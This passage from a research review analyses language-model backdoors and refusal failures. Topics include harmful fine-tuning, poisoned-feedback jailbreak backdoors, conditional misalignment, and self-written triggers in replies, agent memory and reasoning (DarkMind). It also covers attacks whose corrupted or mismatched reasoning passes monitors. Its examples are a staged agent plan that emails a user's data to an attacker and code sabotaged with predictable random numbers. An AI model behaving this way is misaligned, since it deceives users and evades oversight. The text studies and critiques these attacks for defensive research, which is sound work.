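Protecting the opening is enough only if a refusal, once begun, carries on to the end. Suppose a model opens with a refusal with probability 0.95. The refusal has ten sentences, and each has a 0.05 chance of turning into the help that the model has just declined to give. If these chances are independent, the probability of a complete refusal is

$$0.95 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.57$$

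In this invented example, most of the risk comes after the opening. The model fails on about 43 requests in 100, and only 5 of those failures happen at the opening. Making the opening perfect would raise the probability of a complete refusal to just 0.60, while halving the chance that each later sentence switches to complying would raise it to 0.74.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight model for programming, on harmful cybersecurity examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. They grouped the requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal, and counted the replies that opened with a refusal and then became harmful.

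| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Refusals that turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76.5%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (68.8%) |

In total, 83 of the 110 replies began by refusing and then provided harmful content. A test that checks only the opening would count all 83 as safe. A stronger initial refusal seems to help a little, but the groups are small and the data come from one model and one training set.

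This result seems to conflict with the finding that pretrained models became safe once their replies began with an apology. Those models probably became safe because they were trained only on ordinary text, in which little follows "I cannot". Fine-tuning on harmful answers makes harmful text more likely throughout the reply, apparently even after an apology.

Different training data seem to damage different parts of a refusal. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on harmful examples from general topics, its average probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.86 to 0.05. After fine-tuning on the cybersecurity examples, that probability was still at least 0.6 for 100 of the 110 requests. The comparison is rough because the test requests were different. Still, the general examples did more harm even on programming tasks, where the model trained on them complied with 91.6%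 to 98.5% of requests in three benchmarks. A provider that screened customers' data only for malicious code could miss the more damaging examples.

The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers to make this distinction from the internal states of three models. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the later layers, the scores stayed above 0.97, even though the models complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful requests. The researchers trained new classifiers after the fine-tuning, so the scores show that the information was still there, but not that the original safety mechanism was intact.

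### A defence for the whole refusal

Tian and colleagues designed a defence, SafeHold, for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The company picks eight harmful prompts and writes one standard refusal. At every training step it adds two terms to the loss from the customer's examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{opening}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

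The opening term grows as the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the eight prompts move away from the original model's. The refusal term is the usual training loss on every token of the standard refusal. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term. The company doesn't need to identify which of the customer's examples are harmful.

The researchers tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks of harmful programming requests. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, undefended models complied with 95.1% of requests on average, compared with 23.1% for models defended with SafeHold and 47.4% for the best of five competing defences. The original models complied with 52.0% before any fine-tuning, so the SafeHold models were safer than the originals even after harmful fine-tuning. The SafeHold models also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts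 than the originals (2.7% against 4.3%) and solved more ordinary programming problems (48.4% against 42.0%).

The most informative test left out parts of the defence.

| What the defence protected | Average compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1% |
| The opening probabilities | 71.9% |
| The opening probabilities and the first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| The full refusal, without the opening term | 43.3% |
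| The opening probabilities and the full refusal | 23.1% |

The 61.7% and 23.1% results differ only in whether the model was trained on the remaining tokens of the refusal. This is direct evidence that the continuation needs its own protection.

Qi and colleagues nevertheless reduced harmful answers to 4.6% with a defence that concentrates on five tokens. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because their penalty covered five positions rather than one, also applied weakly to later tokens, and was tested against 100 harmful examples rather than 300. Tian and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so these experiments don't show which defence would do better under the same attack.

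SafeHold's effectiveness also depends on the weight of its refusal term. At the standard weight, the DeepSeek model complied with 34.8% of requests on average. Compliance rose to 69.7% when the weight was halved and to 59.2% when it was doubled. Even at the standard weight, Mistral complied with 32% to 45% of requests, depending on the benchmark. All the attacks were plain harmful fine-tuning, and the eight prompts contain no trigger, so it remains unknown whether SafeHold would stop a customer from planting a backdoor.

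### Refusals that fail only on a condition

The models that Tian and colleagues attacked had no activation condition. They would comply with a harmful request from anyone, so a tester who asked a few harmful questions would notice the problem. Qi and colleagues produced both this unconditional compliance and a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the rates of harmful answers can be compared directly.

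| Version of the model | Harmful request alone | Harmful request with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| After plain harmful fine-tuning | 88.9% | not applicable |
| After planting a backdoor | 7.6% | 90.9% |
| Backdoor training with the opening protected | 1.9% | 10.9% |

Someone who tried 100 harmful requests without the trigger would get about 89 harmful answers from the openly damaged model and about 8 from the backdoored one. The original model would give fewer, but a tester who couldn't compare the two might attribute the 8 to imperfect safety training. The last row shows that protecting the opening also weakened the backdoor, even though the defender did not know the trigger.

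Rando and Tramèr (2023) introduced the idea of a universal jailbreak backdoor in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Earlier backdoors in language models had narrow targets, such as negative statements about a chosen person. Rando and Tramèr wanted one secret string that would make a model comply with any harmful request, including requests that never appeared in training. In their attack, someone the developer pays to compare replies submits some false judgements.

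This attacker has to get the backdoor through two stages of training. The first trains a reward model to predict human judgements, and this model proved easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the judgements cut its accuracy at picking the safer of two replies from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, so it scored the harmful reply higher more often than not. Its accuracy on clean conversations hardly changed, even with 10% of the judgements poisoned.

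The second stage, in which the language model learns from the reward model's scores, was much harder to corrupt. The attacker can influence the prompts and scores at this stage but can't write the replies, so the language model has to produce a harmful reply by itself before the corrupted scores can reward it. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to poison around 5% of the judgements for the backdoor to survive. Fewer were enough when training ran longer or the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. The experiment assumed that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages.

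Someone who fine-tunes a model directly doesn't face this obstacle, because the training examples contain the replies. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang et al., 2024) compared five such attacks, including a version of virtual prompt injection, on four open-weight models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, with ranges covering the five attacks.

| Model | Original, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
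|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 27–38% | 82–88% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11% | 9–12% | 84–96% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34% | 32–38% | 79–88% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 51–62% | 86–94% |

Only the 13-billion-parameter Llama fits the textbook description of a backdoor, although the right-hand column alone makes all four models' backdoors look equally effective. It refused as firmly as before without the trigger and almost never with it. The smaller Llama-2 also became less safe without the trigger, so its damage combines a backdoor with a general loss of refusals. Mistral complied with 84% of harmful requests before it was backdoored. Without the trigger, its backdoored versions refused more often than the original, and the trigger mostly restored the original compliance rate.

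An attack success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rates for the same model when the condition is absent and for the original, unmodified model. More recent attacks do better on this comparison. *bi-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models complied at least 98.9% of the time when the trigger was present and at most 12.1% of the time when it was absent.

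Nearly all of these experiments used inserted strings as cues. They are good evidence that a model can learn to refuse or comply depending on a cue, but they don't show how well it would learn a cue in its own earlier text or in a setting.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Harmful examples from general topics ruined a programming model's refusals, which shows that damage can spread from one subject to another. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a more surprising case of this spread, which they named emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, although its training data contained none of these behaviours.

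The discovery led to proposals for preventing the effect, such as mixing the bad examples with good ones or training on good examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that these measures can leave the model misaligned on prompts related to the bad examples. In one experiment they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make money quickly, but it did so 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

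The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the resulting models general questions, some with an instruction to format the answer as program text. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the questions with this instruction, and GPT-4.1 to 31.2%. Without the instruction, GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1 below 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

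Later training on good examples did not reliably remove the conditional misbehavior. After 10,000 such examples, models first trained on insecure code could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

A third measure, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable in context, for example by saying that cheating on a task is allowed. This prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but including the statement in a prompt then triggered it. Harmless statements of a similar form also triggered it, including some with the opposite meaning. These triggers were weaker but still worked when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning.

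In conditional misalignment, the model learns the condition from whatever the bad examples have in common. Nobody planted the condition, so this isn't a backdoor in the strict sense. An attacker may therefore not need to design a condition carefully, since a consistent topic or format in the poisoned examples can be enough. However, the rates are far below those of a deliberate jailbreak backdoor, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial.

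## Triggers that the model writes itself

Every token a model generates becomes part of its input, so a model's own text can activate a backdoor just as a user's text can. A self-written trigger may appear in an earlier reply, an agent's saved notes, or the reasoning before an answer.

### A word in an earlier reply

Chat software usually sends a model the whole conversation, including the model's own replies, each time the user adds a message. In October 2026, *The Model Plants the Trigger* described a jailbreak backdoor that relies on this. The user first asks an innocent question, and the model gives an innocent answer that contains a certain ordinary word. If the user then makes a harmful request, the model complies. Without that word in the first answer, it is supposed to refuse the same request.

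Let $s$ be the developer's standing instructions, $H$ the conversation so far, $u$ the user's latest message, $t$ the trigger and $a^*$ the payload. A trigger-token backdoor aims for

$$P_\theta(a^* \mid s, H, u \oplus t) \approx 1$$

while the answer-side backdoor aims for

$$P_\theta(a^* \mid s, H_t, u) \approx 1$$

where $H_t$ is a history in which one of the model's replies contains $t$. In the first case, a filter that removes $t$ from the latest message restores the refusal. In the second, the latest message contains nothing to remove, apart from the harmful request itself.

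The model processes its earlier replies like any other input, so the backdoor would presumably also activate if somebody else wrote a reply containing the trigger word and labelled it as the model's. "Self-written" therefore describes how the word normally gets into the conversation.

### Results when the word appears

The researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B and DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 conversations each, at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. These rates count only the conversations that contain both the trigger and the payload, so the attacker contributed more data in total than these percentages.

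During testing, each model wrote its own first reply. Some conversations opened with a question likely to make the model use the word, and others with an ordinary question. For the 5% rate, the table shows how often the models complied with a harmful second message.

| Model | The word appeared | The word failed to appear after a question meant to elicit it | Ordinary first exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
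| Llama 2 | 93.8% | 11.1% | 2% |
| Mistral | 100% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Gemma | 100% | 17.3% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8% | 0% | 0% |

At all three poisoning rates, compliance was between 84% and 100% when the word had appeared, and at most 4% after an ordinary first exchange. A harmless second message got a normal answer at least 97% of the time, even when the word had appeared. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, no poisoned model scored more than 0.44 points below its original version.

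These controls show that the models had not simply stopped refusing. However, the researchers did not report how often the original models complied in the same conversations. This omission matters most for Mistral, because *BackdoorLLM* found that an unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 84% of harmful requests. The two studies used different test requests and possibly different versions of the model, but the fine-tuning may have made Mistral refuse more often in ordinary conversations. If so, a customer comparing the two versions could mistake the backdoored one for the safer model.

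The evaluation used fixed rules, rather than human readers or a judge model, to classify replies to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. Such rules can misclassify a useless or evasive reply as harmful.

### Success over a whole conversation

The headline success rates leave out every conversation in which the word never appeared. The study reports the share in which it did appear separately, as the trigger induction rate. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a conversation goes the way the attacker planned from start to finish:

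$$P(\text{success}) = P(t \in a_1) \times P(\text{complies} \mid t \in a_1)$$

where $a_1$ is the model's first reply. For Llama 2 at a 5% poisoning rate, the induction rate was 60%, so the result is $0.60 \times 0.9375$, or about 56%. Gemma's perfect score becomes 22%.

| Model | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 56.3% | 54.2% | 64.1% |
| Mistral | 50.5% | 41.0% | 48.5% |
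| Gemma | 22.0% | 34.0% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.6% | 42.6% | 47.3% |

The small sample adds some uncertainty. Each test had 200 turns, or 100 two-turn conversations, so Gemma's 100% success rate at the lowest poisoning rate is based on about 25 conversations. A backdoor that worked 95% of the time would still succeed 25 times in a row with probability $0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$.

The researchers argue that the product understates the attack's success rate. They chose varied opening questions so that some would fail to elicit the word, because they needed to measure how the models behaved without it. A real attacker would use only the questions that worked best. In an appendix, they picked five such questions by hand and asked every poisoned model each question 40 times. The word appeared in all 200 replies from each model at each poisoning rate. They therefore treat the conditional success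 rate as the success rate of the whole attack.

This is a fair argument if the attacker can test questions in advance. Five reliable questions are enough, even though most others fail. But the researchers did not follow the 200 replies in the appendix with harmful requests, so the near-perfect rate for the full attack combines results from two separate experiments. That rate is probably about right if the word has the same effect after the five chosen questions as after the varied ones.

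The choice of trigger word also matters. With two alternative words, induction rates on varied questions ranged from 37% to 90%, and compliance after the word appeared ranged from 73% to 100%. Both rates were highest for Mistral at a 5% poisoning rate, where one of the alternatives appeared in 90% of first replies and the model always complied afterward. For the same kind of attack, the product of the two rates can be anywhere from 22% to 90% before the attacker starts selecting questions.

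Someone who doesn't know about the backdoor would rarely activate it. The main trigger word appeared in 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges in three public collections of conversations, and the payload also requires a harmful request. A topic-based backdoor like virtual prompt injection, by contrast, affects ordinary users who ask ordinary questions. The answer-side backdoor mainly serves people who want forbidden help and know how to start the conversation, and it endangers those they might harm.

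### How much depends on the first question

Instead of typing the trigger, the attacker has to type something that leads the model to write it. The researchers describe the attack as independent of "any external input features". This description is accurate for the harmful second message but much less accurate for the conversation as a whole, because the opening question determines whether the trigger word is likely to appear.

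The control conversations suggest that the opening question itself may have had some influence. At the 5% poisoning rate, Gemma complied with about 13 of 75 harmful requests when the opening question was meant to elicit the word but Gemma answered without it. After ordinary opening questions, it complied with 1 in 100. If the word alone controlled the backdoor, the two figures should be similar. Gemma may have learned to respond partly to the subject of the exchange or to words with related meanings, or the scoring rules may have misjudged some replies. The difference was smaller at higher poisoning rates (6.2% versus 1%, then 8.9% versus 2%), and DeepSeek-R1 showed no difference at 5%.

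Two further tests, which the study does not include, would help settle the matter. The first would put the word in the user's message and keep it out of the reply. If the model still complied, the word would act as a trigger anywhere in the conversation, and the attack would be an ordinary trigger-token backdoor delivered in an unusual way. The second would use near-synonyms of the word in the reply, much like the near-trigger test for secret strings.

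The experiment does show that a fixed word can activate a jailbreak backdoor even when no user message contains it. A defender who knew the word could find it in the full transcript but not in a log of the user's messages, so filters that inspect only user input do little against this attack.

### A weaker refusal signal

Refusal depends partly on a direction in a model's internal state, so the researchers checked whether the word changed the model's position along it. They estimated the refusal direction $r$ for Llama 2 from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Then they prepared 100 pairs of conversations with the same harmful request at the end. Within each pair, the model's earlier reply differed by one word, which was either the trigger or a neutral alternative. For each conversation they calculated

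$$p = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the internal state at the request's last token. A larger $p$ means a stronger refusal signal. With the neutral word the average was 71.04, and with the trigger it was 67.89. The signal was weaker in 95 of the 100 pairs.

A shift this consistent is very unlikely to be chance, but its meaning is less certain. A drop of 3.15 is about 4% of the starting value. We can't tell whether that is enough to turn a refusal into compliance without knowing how far apart harmful and harmless requests usually lie on this scale. The researchers measured only the model's final layer. They also did not run the same pairs through an unpoisoned Llama 2, and swapping one word for another might shift the signal slightly in any model.

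The measurement also doesn't show that the weaker signal causes the compliance. A causal test like the one Arditi and colleagues ran would restore the missing 3.15 in the poisoned model and check whether the model refused again. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for a link between the word and the refusal signal falls short of the "direct representation-level proof" that the researchers claim.

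### Later turns and saved notes

In all these conversations, the harmful request came immediately after the reply containing the word. The researchers list this as a limitation because they don't know whether the word would still work after several unrelated exchanges. The attack also can't work when each request starts a new conversation, and a strict system prompt or restricted word choice could keep the word from appearing.

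According to *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), most backdoor studies measure the response that follows activation and don't examine what happens after the user replies.

An agent can keep a self-written trigger for much longer if it saves notes between sessions. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to carry out a hidden plan in stages and record the current stage in memory. The attacker inserts a secret string once, in the first session. After that, the agent's notes are part of what triggers each stage.

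Suppose the cooking assistant keeps notes on its user. After the user pastes in a text that contains S, the assistant writes "stage 1" in its notes. A week later the user gives it access to a shopping list. The combination of "stage 1" and the list activates the next step, in which the assistant copies the list into its notes and writes "stage 2". When it next has access to email, it sends the list to the attacker. If $s$ is the recorded stage and $\sigma$ is what the agent finds in the current session, every step follows the rule

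$$(s, \sigma) \mapsto (\delta(s, \sigma), \lambda(s, \sigma))$$

where $\delta$ gives the next stage to record and $\lambda$ gives the action to take. If the session doesn't offer what the plan needs, the stage stays the same and the agent waits.

Dai and colleagues tested a plan of this kind on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each trial lasted five sessions, including some in which the agent had to wait. On average, the agents completed the whole sequence correctly in 71.7% to 94.7% of trials, depending on the model. Without the initial string, they took at least one step of the plan in 0% to 7.3% of trials but attempted the final step in no more than 0.7%.

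Each training example covered only one stage, so training never included a complete run. At test time, the agents connected the stages through notes they had written themselves. When the researchers replaced the training examples for one stage with harmless ones, that stage failed while the others mostly continued to work.

These results show more strongly than the answer-side study that self-written text can control later behaviour, because the trials measure the full sequence and not just the last step. But they don't show that a word buried in a long conversation stays effective, since the software placed the agent's notes at the start of every session. The attack also begins with an inserted string, so it combines a trigger-token backdoor with self-written triggers. Clearing the memory after the first session should stop the plan, because the agent would have no record of which stage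 it had reached.

Besides saved notes, a model's ordinary outputs could carry hidden information from one interaction to another, a possibility that Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) had already raised in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*.

### Conditions that appear in the reasoning

A self-written trigger can also take effect within a single response. Many models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor that activates when something specific appears in this reasoning, such as an arithmetic operation or a common word.

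The attacker in this scenario builds a customised app on top of a commercial model. Platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store let people do this by writing instructions that are included in every conversation. The attacker adds a rule telling the model to alter its work when the condition appears. This requires no training or access to the weights, and the attacker never changes the users' questions.

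Triggers differ in when they change the reasoning. An instant trigger changes it as soon as the condition appears. Suppose a recipe for four people needs 300 g of flour, and a user asks a cooking assistant how much to buy for ten people, plus 50 g for dusting. A correct chain of thought divides 300 by 4 to get 75, multiplies by 10 to get 750, and adds 50 to get 800 g. If a hidden rule adds 5 to the result of any division, the chain becomes 80, then 800, then 850 g. Multiplying by 10 turns the error of 5 g into 50 g, although every step after the first is correct.

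A retrospective trigger leaves the original reasoning alone. The model reaches 800 g, checks whether its working included a division, and then adds another step that changes the answer, perhaps by doubling it. If $q$ is the question, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the correct steps and $f$ turns the steps into an answer, the two forms can be written in simplified notation as

$$R_{\text{instant}} = f(q, \; r_1 \oplus \dots \oplus r_{i-1} \oplus r'_i \oplus \dots \oplus r'_n)$$

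$$R_{\text{retrospective}} = f(q, \; r_1 \oplus \dots \oplus r_n \oplus r'_{n+1} \oplus \dots \oplus r'_{n+m})$$

where a prime marks a step that the backdoor has changed or added. The check matters for precision. In one experiment with GPT-4o, removing the instruction to review the finished reasoning raised the number of false activations from 13 to 44.

The same question may activate the backdoor on one occasion and not on another. If the assistant instead adds 300 g for four people, 300 g for four more and 150 g for the last two, its working contains no division and the answer is correct. The user's question contains no division sign in either case. With DarkMind, the attacker does not need to insert anything into the user's message, but the message still influences whether the trigger appears, because it makes some kinds of working more likely than others and a common word in the reasoning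 may be repeated from the question.

Later papers describe DarkMind inconsistently. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) calls it a backdoor in the system prompt, which matches the original design. *ShadowCoT* (2025), which presents a rival attack, says that DarkMind encodes its triggers in embeddings, the numerical representations of tokens, but the original rule is written in ordinary language. As with a malicious chat template, a defender has to read the instructions rather than test the model. The platform can usually read them, but the user often can't.

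### How well DarkMind works

Guo and colleagues tested five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3) on eight sets of questions: five on arithmetic, two on common sense and one on joining the last letters of words. They report a trigger success rate, which measures how accurately a model recognised when to activate, and an attack success rate for when it did. On the arithmetic sets, the average attack success rate across models and triggers ranged from 71.4% to 87.5%.

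These two rates can't be multiplied to get a rate for the whole attack, as in the answer-side study. The trigger success rate is an F1 score, which combines missed and false activations in one number and is not a probability.

The arithmetic results have a more serious problem. With the instant triggers, any wrong answer counts as a success, and some of the models were often wrong without a backdoor. The table compares the two error rates for one of these triggers.

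| Model and question set | Wrong answers from the clean app | Wrong answers after activation |
|---|---|---|
| o1, school mathematics | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 6.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice algebra | 57.9% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3, competition mathematics | 78.2% | 50.4% |

The results for o1 and GPT-4o are convincing. GPT-3.5's result is much weaker evidence, because most of its wrong answers would have been wrong anyway. Llama 3 gave wrong answers less often after the backdoor was activated than the clean app did, so its "success rate" of 50.4% doesn't show whether the backdoor worked. The two tests used separately sampled questions, which may explain the lower error rate.

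For the retrospective triggers, an attack succeeded only if the model gave the particular wrong answer the attacker had chosen, so chance errors affect the results less. On one set of common-sense questions, the success rate was 13.4% for Llama 3 and 16.7% for GPT-3.5, compared with 66.5% to 68.5% for the other three models. The gap was wider on the last-letter task, where Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 stayed below 20% and the others reached 94.4% to 99.3%.

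DarkMind worked best on the more capable models, probably because the attack depends on a model following a complicated instruction without mistakes. The weaker models also lost more accuracy on questions that should not have activated the backdoor. Llama 3's accuracy on the last-letter task fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, which an attentive user would probably notice, while GPT-4o's fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. The study's newest model dates from 2025, so the results don't show whether current models would follow such rules or recognise them as malicious.

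The position of the condition also seems to matter. Guo and colleagues examined GPT-4o's reasoning on 125 school mathematics questions, using an instant trigger. The backdoor activated in 23 of 46 cases when the condition appeared in the first or second step, and in 52 of 56 when it appeared in the third step or later. Guo and colleagues suggest that later steps combine the results of earlier ones, so changes are more likely to show there. Few questions needed more than three steps, so the figures for longer reasoning come from very few cases.

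In their last experiment, they built an app on GPT-4o that wrote code for generating verification numbers. When the reasoning touched on security, the app replaced a secure random-number function with a predictable one and left the rest of the code unchanged. The trigger success rate was 98% over five runs of 50 prompts. Even a careful user might miss the payload, because the program still ran and produced numbers that looked random, so it would have passed an ordinary test of whether the code worked.

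## Corrupted reasoning behind an ordinary-looking answer

DarkMind changes a step in the reasoning, and the error carries through to the answer. Other backdoors corrupt only the answer or only the reasoning. Most of these need a trigger phrase in the input, so they are generation-time backdoors in their effect but not in how they are activated. They are still relevant because many people treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer, and these attacks show how much it can differ from the actual process.

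### Four combinations of reasoning and answer

Suppose a cake takes 3 eggs, and someone who already has 5 eggs wants to bake 4 cakes. How many eggs should they buy?

| Reasoning | Answer | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7. Buy 7. |
| Weak or false | Right | Weak: You have 5 already, so buy 7. False: 3 × 4 = 15, and 12 − 5 = 7. Buy 7. |
| Sound-looking | Wrong | 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7. Buy 9. |
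| False | Wrong | 3 × 4 = 14, and 14 − 5 = 9. Buy 9. |

A reader has to check both the answer and the working, because weak or false reasoning can still end in 7, and one reply calculates 7 correctly but then recommends 9. When the answer is wrong, either the working contains a false step or the answer doesn't match it. A hurried reader may still miss the one false step in the last reply, because everything after it is consistent.

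The mismatch between working and answer is possible because the model generates them one after the other. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unreal Thinking*, describe this as two draws:

$$R \sim P(\cdot \mid x), \qquad A \sim P(\cdot \mid x, R)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is the reasoning and $A$ is the answer. The answer depends on the reasoning, but also directly on the prompt. Ordinary training makes $A$ agree with $R$ most of the time, but the formula doesn't require it. Backdoor training can make a phrase in $x$ override the conclusion in $R$.

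Some payloads fall outside this scheme because they change only how much reasoning the model writes. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes one backdoor that makes a model skip its reasoning and another that makes it write far more reasoning than the question needs.

### False steps that lead to a wrong answer

The earliest of these attacks, *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), needed no training. It poisoned the prompt, so it could target commercial models whose weights the attacker couldn't access. Users at the time often placed a few worked examples before their question. The attacker, who might be a dishonest prompt-writing service, alters some of these examples and adds a trigger to the question. The working in the altered examples ends with an extra step, such as multiplying the result by 2.1. The model copies that step when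 it answers the question, so an answer of 7 eggs becomes 14.7.

Across six sets of reasoning questions, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-4 and 76.6% on Llama 2. Poisoned examples that changed the answer without adding the false step succeeded at most 18.3% of the time, so the attack depended on that step. When the researchers asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant, it usually explained that it called for the extra multiplication.

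These rates count replies in which the extra step took effect, even if the rest of the working was wrong. In one test on competition mathematics, Llama 2 followed the false step 82.4% of the time but reached the attacker's exact number only 5.0% of the time, because it so often got the original problem wrong. Shuffling the steps in the worked examples cut the attack's success on GPT-4 from 97.0% to 37.7% for school mathematics, but also lowered the model's normal accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. The models are long out of date, and BadChain matters mostly as a precursor to later attacks.

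*ShadowCoT* moves the attack from the prompt into the weights. It targets attention heads, the parts of a network that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The attacker finds the heads that respond most strongly to one kind of task, such as arithmetic, and changes about 0.15% of the model's parameters. A phrase in the prompt then leads the model to make a subtle error and reason coherently from it. The researchers chose phrases specific to each task because general ones turn up too often in ordinary prompts. They report a 94.4% attack success rate and an 88.4% "hijacking success rate" for the reasoning.

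*DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the model's own errors because invented ones can look out of place. When a capable model gets a problem wrong, its reasoning usually still reads fluently. The researchers trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to make such mistakes whenever the prompt contained an everyday phrase. In a version trained on several similar phrases, new paraphrases also activated the backdoor, so a user could set it off by accident.

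Any wrong answer counts as a success for DecepChain, which raises the problem that made some of DarkMind's arithmetic scores hard to interpret. A simpler backdoor that Shen and colleagues used for comparison gave wrong answers to 95.3% of a set of very hard questions when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the same model got 97.3% of them wrong. The researchers therefore introduced a relative attack score:

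$$\text{RAS} = \frac{\max(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{trigger}},\; 0)}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ and $A_{\text{trigger}}$ are the model's accuracy without and with the trigger. The simpler backdoor scores 0 on those questions. DecepChain scored between 98% and 100% on school mathematics with all four models. On a harder set called Minerva-Math, its scores ranged from 38% to 91%, and the lowest came from a Llama model that solved only 14% of the problems even without the trigger.

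The backdoor also survived retraining by someone who knew the trigger. After the researchers trained one model on 500 triggered questions with correct answers, its relative attack score on school mathematics remained at 99%.

Shen and colleagues tested how convincing the false reasoning was by asking 15 people to rate responses as trustworthy or not. Participants had 30 seconds per response and were told to judge whether the reasoning looked plausible, not to verify it step by step. They trusted DecepChain's responses almost as often as honest ones, and far more often than BadChain's. GPT-4o-mini, which also judged plausibility, accepted at least 99.5% of DecepChain's reasoning on school mathematics and between 81% and 95% on the hardest set.

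The study concludes that people "cannot reliably distinguish" the two kinds of reasoning. The experiment supports this for people who skim. Participants weren't supposed to redo the calculations, so it doesn't show that someone who did would miss the errors.

### Sound reasoning and a different answer

In *MirageBackdoor*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to build a backdoor in which a phrase in the question changes the final answer but not the reasoning. If the reasoning is correct, redoing its calculations won't reveal an error.

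Ordinary fine-tuning teaches this mismatch poorly. If the reasoning has 198 tokens and the answer has 2, the answer supplies only 1% of the terms in the training loss, and the model already tends strongly to give answers that match its reasoning. MirageBackdoor addresses this by training the model on additional text after the visible answer. In use, the software stops at a marker before that text, so the user doesn't see it. A defender who removed the stopping point would presumably see what follows.

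The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, at a poisoning rate of 5%. The models gave the attacker's chosen answer between 83.7% and 95.8% of the time when the trigger was present, depending on the model. The lowest single result was 63.8%. Further training on 1,000 clean examples per question set barely helped, lowering the smallest model's average from 95.8% to 94.0%.

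GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the reasoning on school mathematics as valid in 93% to 98% of cases with the trigger and 92% to 97% without it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would therefore find almost nothing wrong.

An obvious defence is to compare the answer with the conclusion of the working. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5 do this, with puzzling results.

| Question set | Share of backdoored replies detected |
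|---|---|
| ECQA (common sense) | 80.3% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 62.3% |
| MathQA (calculation) | 46.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.7% |

The researchers write that the check works well for structured mathematics and less well for multiple-choice questions, but these figures show nearly the reverse. The 5.7% is especially odd because the working for a school problem normally ends in a number that a reader can compare with the answer. The figures may contain a mistake, or the working may often stop before stating its result. Until someone repeats the test, we don't know how easily a reader could catch this backdoor.

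Zeng and colleagues accept that a consistency check could work in principle. They object mainly that it would raise false alarms and add the overhead of running a second model. The overhead objection is weaker for arithmetic, where a short conventional program could often compare the two numbers.

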